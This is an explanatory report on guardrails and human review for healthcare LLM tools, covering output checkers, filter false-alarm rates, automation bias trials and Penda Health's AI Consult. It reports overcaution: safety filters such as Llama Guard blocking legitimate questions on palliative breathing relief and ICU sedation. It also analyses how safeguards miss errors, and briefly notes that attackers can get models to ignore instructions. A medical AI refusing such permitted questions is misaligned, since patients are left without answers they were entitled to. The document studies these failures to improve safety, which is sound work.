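The software first removes identifying data, so that an outside company's model never receives it. Rules can find anything with a fixed format, such as a date of birth, and a classifier can find names. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* separates direct identifiers, such as medical record numbers, from indirect ones, such as zip codes. Indirect identifiers are harder to remove because they can take any form, such as a patient mentioning that she is the only vet in a small town. Removing too much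 is also dangerous. If a patient with a sore knee wrote that she was "30 weeks" and the software deleted this as a date, the model would not know she was pregnant. Only 26 of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed described how they handled private data.

The next check is for emergencies. Maria's message would pass, but it should not pass if she added that she had been seeing flashing lights since breakfast, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. A list of words such as "bleeding" would miss the flashing lights and raise a false alarm when a patient wrote "no bleeding". Patients also play symptoms down. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes testing medical chatbots with simulated users. Its test of a Kenyan chatbot on diabetes and lifestyle covered whether the chatbot escalated signs of pre-eclampsia, vaginal bleeding and reduced fetal movements,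 even when the user made light of them.

A classifier or instructions to the model may also limit the topics the chatbot can discuss. In *SIM-UT*, local experts defined these limits separately for each chatbot, and the South African one had to keep to ear problems. A limit that is too tight could reject Maria's question because it mentions a knee. Limits on what the software can do are stronger than limits on what it may discuss, because an attacker might get a model to ignore an instruction but cannot make it use a function that the software lacks. Doctronic says its Utah prescription system has limits on what it can do and cannot, for example, change a dose.

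The software then searches a set of approved documents, such as the clinic's leaflets, and adds the closest passages to the prompt. This makes the model less likely to invent an answer, but the answer still depends on the quality of those passages. If the search returned a general leaflet that calls ibuprofen suitable for most adults, Maria could get a wrong answer that cites a genuine source. The source may also be out of date. Lubell reports that an AI agent at Rush University System for Health in Chicago gave out wrong clinic hours because it had copied them from a website that was two or three days behind. The model can also exaggerate what a source shows. *Confident but unsupported*, a paper on assessing whether drugs cause liver injury, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence.

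Once the model has drafted an answer, another check compares it with the approved passages. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system that scores each draft for safety risk and hallucination before a patient sees it. Such a check should catch an invented dose, but it may miss a correct quotation from the wrong leaflet. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which presents a guardrail model trained for medicine, gives an example in which an answer cited a US guideline on statins for a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL, although the recommendation excludes levels above 190. The patient may well have needed a statin, but the cited recommendation did not justify prescribing one.

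Finally, the software releases the answer, returns a refusal, reruns the model for another answer, or transfers the conversation to a nurse, which only protects the patient if a nurse is available.

### A dictionary check for drug names

Some of the most detailed measurements of individual guardrails come from drug safety, where companies collect reports of suspected side effects. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to translate such reports from Japanese into English. An invented drug name in a translation could raise a false alarm about one product and hide a real problem with another. The drug company GSK supplied the reports and paid for the study. The model was weak by today's standards, and experts found wrong drug names or drug information in 60% of 210 translations and judged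 only 35% to be clinically accurate.

The main guardrail was a rule that flagged a case if a drug appeared in only one of two texts, the Japanese report or its English translation. Software searched both texts for drugs, using a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had made up. The sample was small, so even if each case had contained one invented name, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

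The rule missed some misspelled drug names because the misspellings were not in the dictionary and the same drug was spelled correctly elsewhere in the translation. It worked less well for side effects, where many terms had no match even in human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because side effects contain more ordinary words.

A second guardrail screened out documents that did not look like side-effect reports, by measuring how much each differed from past reports. Given one real report and one irrelevant document, it would rate the irrelevant one as more unusual about 80% of the time. The test used only 25 irrelevant documents, 14 of them Wikipedia articles.

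The third guardrail highlighted words about which the model was uncertain. It used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is close to zero if the model gives one drug name a probability of 99%, and high if it gives ten names 10% each. The clinically accurate translations had higher entropy than the bad ones, the opposite of what one would expect, so the model seems to have been more confident when it was wrong. A company that sent only high-entropy translations to a reviewer would have tended to let the worse ones through.

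The dictionary did best because its target was exact. A hospital could use a similar rule to flag any drug in a scribe's note that nobody mentioned in the consultation. The rule would not flag a note recording that a patient had started a drug when she had stopped it.

### Checking a text against the patient's record

A guardrail has to compare meanings to catch that kind of error. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that does this, similar to the judge that later checked ChatEHR's summaries. An LLM splits a text into short claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". The system searches the patient's record for up to 50 related facts. The LLM then labels each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason. In one case, a summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening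 septic shock. VeriFact labelled this claim as not supported because the nursing notes recorded that the intubation was for a procedure.

The team tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from human-written and LLM-written summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the group of 25 spent 1,618 hours on the task. These are the results for the LLM-written summaries:

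| Unit checked | VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. Their comparison slightly favours VeriFact because they scored it against a consensus of clinicians, which contains fewer mistakes than the individual labels they scored each clinician against. A fairer test would also compare each clinician with the consensus.

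Most statements in the LLM-written summaries were true, but clinicians often disagreed about the rest. Agreement was 34% on individual claims that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", roughly what we would see if usually only one of the three clinicians chose that label. A hospital that uses a tool to flag unsupported claims can expect its staff to disagree about many of the alerts.

Finding the relevant evidence matters as much as judging claims against it. When VeriFact only classified claims as supported or unsupported by the record, retrieving 50 facts instead of five raised agreement from 72% to 89% in one of the best set-ups. With too few facts, it missed the evidence for true claims.

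Agreement on the same yes-or-no question was about 79% for doctors' summaries. The doctors had used information missing from the available notes, such as bedside conversations. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a clinician adds new information to an LLM's draft. It would therefore make more sense to check an ambient scribe's note against the transcript.

Like ChatEHR's judge, VeriFact cannot detect omissions. It also treats the record as true, so if an old note contains a wrong diagnosis, a summary that repeats it will pass. For a new patient with few records, VeriFact will raise many alerts. It can also make mistakes when splitting text into claims. One extracted claim was that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. VeriFact cannot check claims that its LLM fails to extract, and *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues,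 2025) found that LLMs can be inconsistent in extracting facts from clinical notes and can extract too few.

### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when unsafe messages are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are unsafe. A filter catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

Unsafe messages caught: 0.95 × 50 = about 48

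False alarms: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199

Share of alerts that are real: 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 199) = about 19%

About one in five alerts is correct, and the filter misses two or three unsafe messages. If 500 of the messages were unsafe, about 71% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore of little use until the hospital knows how common unsafe messages are among its own patients.

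Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, measured four ready-made filters. They used 1,100 harmful questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning, and 1,000 harmless ones from a medical exam dataset. The last three columns of this table apply their results to the 10,000 messages in the example:

| Filter | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
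|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 49 | 736 | 6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 96.6% | 3.8% | 48 | 378 | 11% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.9% | 5.3% | 47 | 527 | 8% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 46.0% | 0.2% | 23 | 20 | 54% |

For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, the table uses Li and colleagues' counts because their percentages for harmful questions (97.5% and 98.5%) don't match those counts.

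OpenAI's filter would bother staff least but miss more than half of the unsafe messages. Llama Guard would miss almost none, but staff would have to deal with about 15 false alarms for each real one. The numbers would be different with actual patients, because Li and colleagues worded about 40% of the harmful questions as professional enquiries, and few patients write that way.

These general filters look for harmful content, not medical errors, so they may miss a polite, well-meant answer that gives ten times the right dose. MedGuard's developers trained it to judge medical answers for safety, ethics and compliance with rules. Its largest version had an average F1 score of 87.4% on their own test. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a filter catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

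Half of the answers in that test were unsafe, which makes the score look better than it would in a clinic. If MedGuard classified 87.4% of both the safe and the unsafe answers correctly, it wrongly flagged about 12.6% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 50 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, it would catch about 44 of them and raise about 1,250 false alarms, so about one alert in 30 would be correct. It might do better on ordinary answers, because the test paired each safe answer with an unsafe one to the same question. But its developers chose to label an answer unsafe whenever there was too little information to be sure, which could happen often in a busy chatbot.

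### What over-blocking costs patients

A false alarm means someone with a reasonable question gets no answer or has to wait for one. Llama Guard blocked a question about which drugs relieve severe breathing distress in dying patients, and another about how to prevent sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing in intensive care. People with the most sensitive questions, for example about overdoses, addiction or the end of life, are probably the most likely to be wrongly refused.

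Blocking a request that really is dangerous can also withhold help. Someone who asks about a lethal dose, for example, may need a crisis line, which a bare refusal does not provide. When Li and colleagues added Llama Guard to a small Llama model that already handled harmful questions well, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful replies, such as pointing the person to proper care, fell from 96.2% to 1.3%.

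False alarms also add up when a chatbot has several checks. If each of five independent checks wrongly stops 2% of harmless messages, together they will block about 10% (1 − 0.98^5). If Maria's message is one of these, she might take the ibuprofen anyway. A hospital can reduce this harm by giving each check its own response, such as an urgent handover for a possible emergency or the right clinic's phone number for a question outside the chatbot's topic.

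### Evaluations of whole systems

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five rule-based checks. They included checks that the output was in the right format, was complete and stayed within the model's authority. If an output failed, the system asked the model to repair it. In one version of the test, the system withheld any output the model could not repair and referred the case to a clinician. In the other, no clinician was available and unrepaired outputs went to the user.

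The largest test used 2,935 scenarios, which the team built from 645 patient encounters at three US hospital sites. These are the results for two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model:

| Result with the checks on | 70B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that passed | 98% | About 36% |
| Rule-breaking outputs that reached users, with handover | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule-breaking outputs that reached users, without handover | 2.4% | About 65% |

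Without any checks, 24.9% of the larger model's outputs broke a rule. With a handover to clinicians, both models looked perfectly safe, but the smaller one did so by leaving most of the work to them.

The violation rates of zero are weaker evidence than they appear, because the guardrail's own checks largely determined what counted as breaking a rule. Wu and colleagues therefore asked an emergency physician to review 50 cases from the larger model without knowing which ones the system had passed. Of the 30 outputs that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. None of the 20 withheld cases was harmful, but all lacked critical information, because the replacement message mostly told the user to consult a provider. With one reviewer and 30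 released outputs, the true share of harmful ones could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, and even 7% would be worrying for a system with a violation rate of zero.

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 primary care patients and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at their visit. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never had to. With only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be up to about 3%, by the rule of three. No patient needed to be sent to emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would handle an emergency safely.

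*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a much larger test of 306,965 interactions with an AI care agent before its launch. Clinicians talked to the agent and flagged safety concerns, and physicians ruled on the complex cases. The vendor reports that safety improved over four versions. A test of this size can reveal rare failures, but clinicians may describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients do. Neither study compared the same product with and without its guardrails, so neither can show how much of the safety came from the guardrails rather than the model.

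### Which guardrails a hospital can set

An organisation that builds its own chatbot usually combines a ready-made filter with its own rules. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes this setup in ARC, a voice assistant that researchers tested with people aged 65 and over. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter screened both sides of the conversation for harmful content, and the researchers added rules on self-harm, medical advice, misinformation, abuse and privacy. These rules were instructions to the assistant, for example to state its limitations or redirect the user to support, so they worked only if the model followed them. Dana-Farber's added instruction about copyright also depends on the model following it.

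How much a hospital can change depends mostly on who runs the software:

| Guardrail | Hospital runs its own tool | Hospital buys a finished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for harmful content | Can choose one and set its threshold | Usually fixed by the vendor |
| Removal of identifying data | Can do it before any data leave the hospital | Usually part of the vendor's software |
| Topic limits and escalation rules | Local clinicians can write them | Adjustable if the vendor offers settings |
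| Approved sources | Can choose and update them | Often shared, since the hospital supplies its own documents |
| Check against the record | Can build one | Possible only if the hospital can export the text |
| Person who takes a handover | Hospital staff | Hospital staff, unless the contract provides others |

A hospital with technical staff could add a check like VeriFact to a tool it did not build. VeriFact uses openly available models and ran on a single machine with four graphics processors. Its labelled statements are available to approved researchers as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so a hospital could test its own checker on them before trying it on local records. MedGuard's developers released their test questions but not the model's weights, so a hospital can use the questions to test another filter but cannot install MedGuard.

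A hospital that cannot change a vendor's filter can still measure how often it refuses harmless questions. Staff could send the chatbot 200 ordinary questions from past patient messages, with the names removed, and count the refusals. A filter that blocked 7.4% of harmless questions would refuse about 15 of them, and one that blocked 0.2% would probably refuse none. Staff should also send a few messages describing clear emergencies at three in the morning, to check whether a person responds when the chatbot hands over the conversation.

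## Does human review catch the model's errors?

Some guardrails refer doubtful cases to a clinician, and the most familiar safeguard in healthcare AI is a doctor who reads a draft before signing it. Both make patients safer only if the clinician notices what is wrong. In experiments, clinicians catch some errors in automated advice but accept many others, even after training on how to question it.

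### Four kinds of human review

Human review, which 55% of respondents reported in the 2024 survey, can involve very different amounts of checking:

| Kind of review | What the person does | Where hospitals mainly use it | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Reads each draft, edits it, then signs or sends it | Clinical notes and replies to patient messages | Errors the reader overlooks |
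| Review of flagged cases | Looks only at cases that software or a user has flagged | Patient-facing chatbots | Errors that nobody flagged |
| Later review of a sample | Checks some outputs after their use | Monitoring of notes, summaries and chatbots | Errors outside the sample |
| General supervision | Sets rules, trains staff and answers for the tool, with no fixed check of each output | General-purpose chatbots for staff | Anything the user decides not to check |

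There is time for a person to approve AI-drafted notes and messages because they don't have to be used immediately. NHS England requires this approval for ambient scribes. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors saw AI-written ward-round notes in a simulation and expected to be personally responsible for checking and approving every one.

When a chatbot answers patients overnight, a doctor cannot approve each reply before it is sent, so staff usually see only the conversations the chatbot hands over. In the AMIE study, a physician watched every conversation live, but a clinic that did this permanently would save little staff time.

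Reviewing a sample of notes shows how often a tool makes errors but corrects very few of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians checked 356 notes (4.7%) for hallucinations, omissions, bias and material that did not belong. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If 1% of all the notes had a serious error, three or four of those notes would be in the sample and about 72 would be outside it.

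In the Mayo Clinic's pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, an example of general supervision, clinicians decided for themselves which answers to check, and some mentioned the need to "double and triple check the work". Under this kind of supervision, a hospital may never know whether anyone checked a particular answer. Souaid and colleagues recommend training staff to verify answers against sources that link to evidence.

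### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary use, so researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulation where primary care physicians answered patient messages from AI drafts. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) cites that simulation among the evidence that drafts may contain clinically significant errors and harm standards of care. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied AI replies to cancer patients' messages at Mass General Brigham. According to TechTarget, they concluded that the drafts could reduce clinicians' workload and help educate patients, but that a clinician still had to review each draft and add instructions for the patient.

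*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how much wrong LLM advice affects doctors who know that LLMs can be wrong. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's suggestions. Half received the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

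Physicians with the original suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, but both groups saw unaltered advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

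The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made their diagnoses less accurate than at baseline.

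Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
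|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggested category was wrong. They were assigning each image a single category, so the figures do not transfer directly to reading a page of text. LLMs could make the problem worse because their text sounds so confident, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

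The share of errors that reviewers miss varies widely between studies. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. These clinicians may have done better than the radiologists partly because heart tracings are quick to check. In the Kenyan clinics described in *From model failure to system harm*, clinicians kept only about 42% of the harmful LLM recommendations out of the final documentation.

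These studies mostly measure whether people follow wrong advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* points out that automation bias also includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A reviewer might correct a wrong dose in a draft but not notice that the draft omits an allergy.

Clinicians can also reject or ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A hospital that encourages staff to distrust everything a model writes would therefore avoid the model's errors but also lose some of its benefit.

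### How much clinicians edit, and whether they save time

The early trials of message drafts did not show a clear time saving. A 2024 study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, covering 10,679 replies by physicians at UC San Diego, compared 25 physicians who received drafts immediately with 27 who received them later and 70 who did not. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. Some found the drafts useful as a starting point or for adding empathy, while others thought they were too nice or suggested a visit too readily. Seegmiller and colleagues list Garcia and colleagues' Stanford study, also from 2024, among those in which clinicians found drafts useful.

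The physicians' edits could be substantial. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the UC San Diego paper, includes a 103-word draft reply to a patient with elbow pain. The draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy, with directions for finding test results and an offer of another appointment. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. In another example, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second.

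In a newer study at NYU, clinicians replied only about 20 seconds faster with AI drafts, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Reviewing and editing the drafts might offset this saving. If 20 seconds is 7% of the time, a reply without a draft takes nearly five minutes. A clinician who answered 30 messages a day would save about ten minutes.

Better models should need less editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They compared Epic's drafts with replies from two systems that a hospital managed itself:

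| Source of the draft | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Editing effort on a four-point scale (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| System using GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The clinicians estimated how much editing each draft needed, but nobody timed them. Cao and colleagues chose which messages to include and left out longer exchanges, so the differences could be smaller in everyday use. They did not establish that the better-rated replies were clinically safe.

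Clinicians may need to change a draft that contains no mistakes. Seegmiller and colleagues compared drafts from three small models with clinicians' replies to 300 real messages. Turning a draft into the clinician's own reply would have meant deleting about 93% of the draft's content and adding about 74% of the final reply's content. The drafts did better on general themes, such as a plan for follow-up, covering about 74% of those in the clinicians' replies. In practice, a busy clinician would probably accept many reasonable drafts that differed from what they would have written.

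The models in that study were especially poor at asking patients for more information. If a patient writes that she feels dizzy, her doctor might ask whether she has started any new tablets, while a model's draft might give only general advice about drinking water. To fix that draft, the doctor would need to notice the missing question as well as correct the advice.

Careful review can easily use up the time that a tool saves. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours and spends an extra 48 seconds checking each note would lose the 16 minutes that scribe users saved in the study cited by Garewal. A hospital that measures only time might therefore count careless review as a success.

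### When the model improves but reviewers relax

Reviewers may become less careful as a model gets better, since trust in a system makes automation bias more likely. In an invented example, 70 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of these, missing 28. The hospital then switches to a better model that makes only ten serious errors in 1,000 drafts. Reviewers now catch only 40%, but they miss just six.

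| | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 1,000 drafts | 70 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 40% |
| Errors corrected | 42 | 4 |
| Errors that reach patients | 28 | 6 |
| Drafts read for each error corrected | 24 | 250 |

Fewer errors reach patients with the better model, although reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Even if they caught none of them, ten errors would get through instead of 28. A hospital therefore shouldn't judge safety only by the share of errors that reviewers catch. A lower catch rate does more harm when the model improves only slightly. If the new model still made 50 serious errors and reviewers caught 40%, 30 would get through, two more than before.

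The example also shows why review gets harder to justify as models improve. If reviewers spend one minute on each draft, reading all 1,000 takes them almost 17 hours. On average, they correct a serious error every 24 minutes with the earlier model, but less than once every four hours with the better one. That time might still be well spent if the error would have killed someone, but the hospital could perhaps prevent more harm by using it differently.

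These results assume that the remaining errors are no more dangerous than the earlier ones, but a better model might stop making obvious mistakes and continue to make plausible ones. They also assume that reviewers introduce no errors of their own and that the number of drafts stays the same. If the new model led the hospital to produce 5,000 drafts instead of 1,000, 30 serious errors would reach patients, slightly more than before.

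### Who is responsible for a missed error?

Critics of human review argue that it can protect hospitals and vendors more than patients. If a doctor signs a note with a wrong dose, the hospital can point to the signature, although it chose the tool and decided how many notes the doctor had to sign that day. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether AI systems will only advise professionals and leave the decisions to them. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows her department's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. High workload, difficult tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and no known measure reliably removes it. Under no-fault compensation, an injured patient could receive money without proving the doctor was to blame.

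One draft in the UC San Diego study already ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited it. If a doctor sent such a draft without reading it, the patient would receive a false assurance that someone had checked it.

The objection is strongest where a hospital demands approval but gives staff no time or means to check. NHS England warns that the organisation may remain liable anyway. But even an imperfect reviewer stops some errors, so review still has some value. Hospitals can also make errors easier to catch, although some methods have better evidence than others.

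Linking each statement in a draft to its source would help reviewers check it faster. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that such links would also reduce deference. Explanations are less reliable, since they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A doctor can compare a dose in the draft with the linked entry in the patient's record, whereas a fluent explanation of the dose might just sound convincing. However, source links don't reveal what a draft has left out.

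Forced checks require a clinician to do something before continuing, such as confirming each new drug separately. They should work best when limited to a few dangerous items. If every note needs ten confirmations, staff will probably learn to click through them without reading.

Training alone did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial. Since every participant had the same training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an additional remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The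 rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for the improvement. The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because other models may easily recognise an error that a researcher inserted but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself.

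A second reviewer could catch some of the errors the first one misses. In the example with 70 errors, two reviewers who each caught 60% independently would let through about 11 errors instead of 28. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because a plausible error can fool both, and each may check less carefully if they expect the other to check. Reviewing every note twice would also be expensive, so it would make more sense to reserve second reviews for high-risk outputs such as chemotherapy instructions.

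Heavy workload is a known cause of automation bias, so a hospital could cap the number of drafts a clinician reviews in a session or set aside time for reviewing them. Either measure would reduce the time savings that probably persuaded the hospital to buy the tool.

Many professionals also want their organisation to run checks. In *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026), 51% of 335 respondents worried about overreliance on technology, and 81% of those favoured regular audits. Only 1.46% of the people invited completed the survey, so these views may not be typical. An audit could include planted errors in a test environment, as in the experiments. If staff missed 40% of them, the hospital would know its review process was weak before a patient was harmed, and could not reasonably blame the next missed error on one doctor's carelessness.

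### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and an LLM checks them for mistakes, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o.

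When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the model the record so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

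Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool between January and April 2025. The study covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. For clinicians without access, the model ran silently, so the team could see which alerts they would have received. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found when clinicians had access:

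| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main study period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left problems unresolved almost as often as those who could not. The alerts were sometimes slow or hard to see. Penda fixed the software, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach others and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. This suggests that feedback on people's own work can change how they use a tool, although Penda changed the software and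 the coaching at around the same time.

Treatment errors remained common with the tool. The relative reductions imply that the physicians found them in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. Even when the final result for treatment was green, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits. Agreement between the physicians was low, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so independent evidence is particularly valuable.

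The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult, compared with 13.0 without it. For a network with 1,000 visits a day, that would add roughly 57 hours of clinicians' time a day. The gap was widest in visits where the model ran most often, which suggests that clinicians spent much of the extra time dealing with alerts.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients had died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access and so did not see the model's red alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access. The model had recommended giving oxygen, but the team could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alert. In three other cases, the model missed the problem; one of these involved a drug that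 was unsafe in early pregnancy.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first result was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. The share would probably have risen if clinicians had relied on the model to catch their mistakes. However, the study lasted only 11 weeks, so it cannot rule out a loss of skill over several years.

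A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients benefited. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

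The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a small benefit, because treatment failures are rare in primary care. The records did improve. An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient to run. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may not be inevitable. Senior researcher Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

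The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. These clinicians more often failed to act on good advice, unlike the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who trusted wrong advice too much.

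Timing may explain part of the difference. A draft or suggestion that arrives before a clinician has decided can shape the decision, but acting on an alert that arrives afterwards means admitting a mistake. When Penda designed the tool, it had noticed that clinicians who saw an alert only as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. Penda therefore made the model check each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on to the next.

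## Do healthcare organisations train models on clinicians' feedback?

Developers can train a model on doctors' corrections to its drafts, but few healthcare organisations seem to do so. Savage, Ma and colleagues wrote in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025) that few medical uses of LLMs had involved fine-tuning. The documented cases come mostly from technology companies and research groups, and several use clinicians' judgements less directly than the term "human feedback" suggests.

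### Supervised fine-tuning

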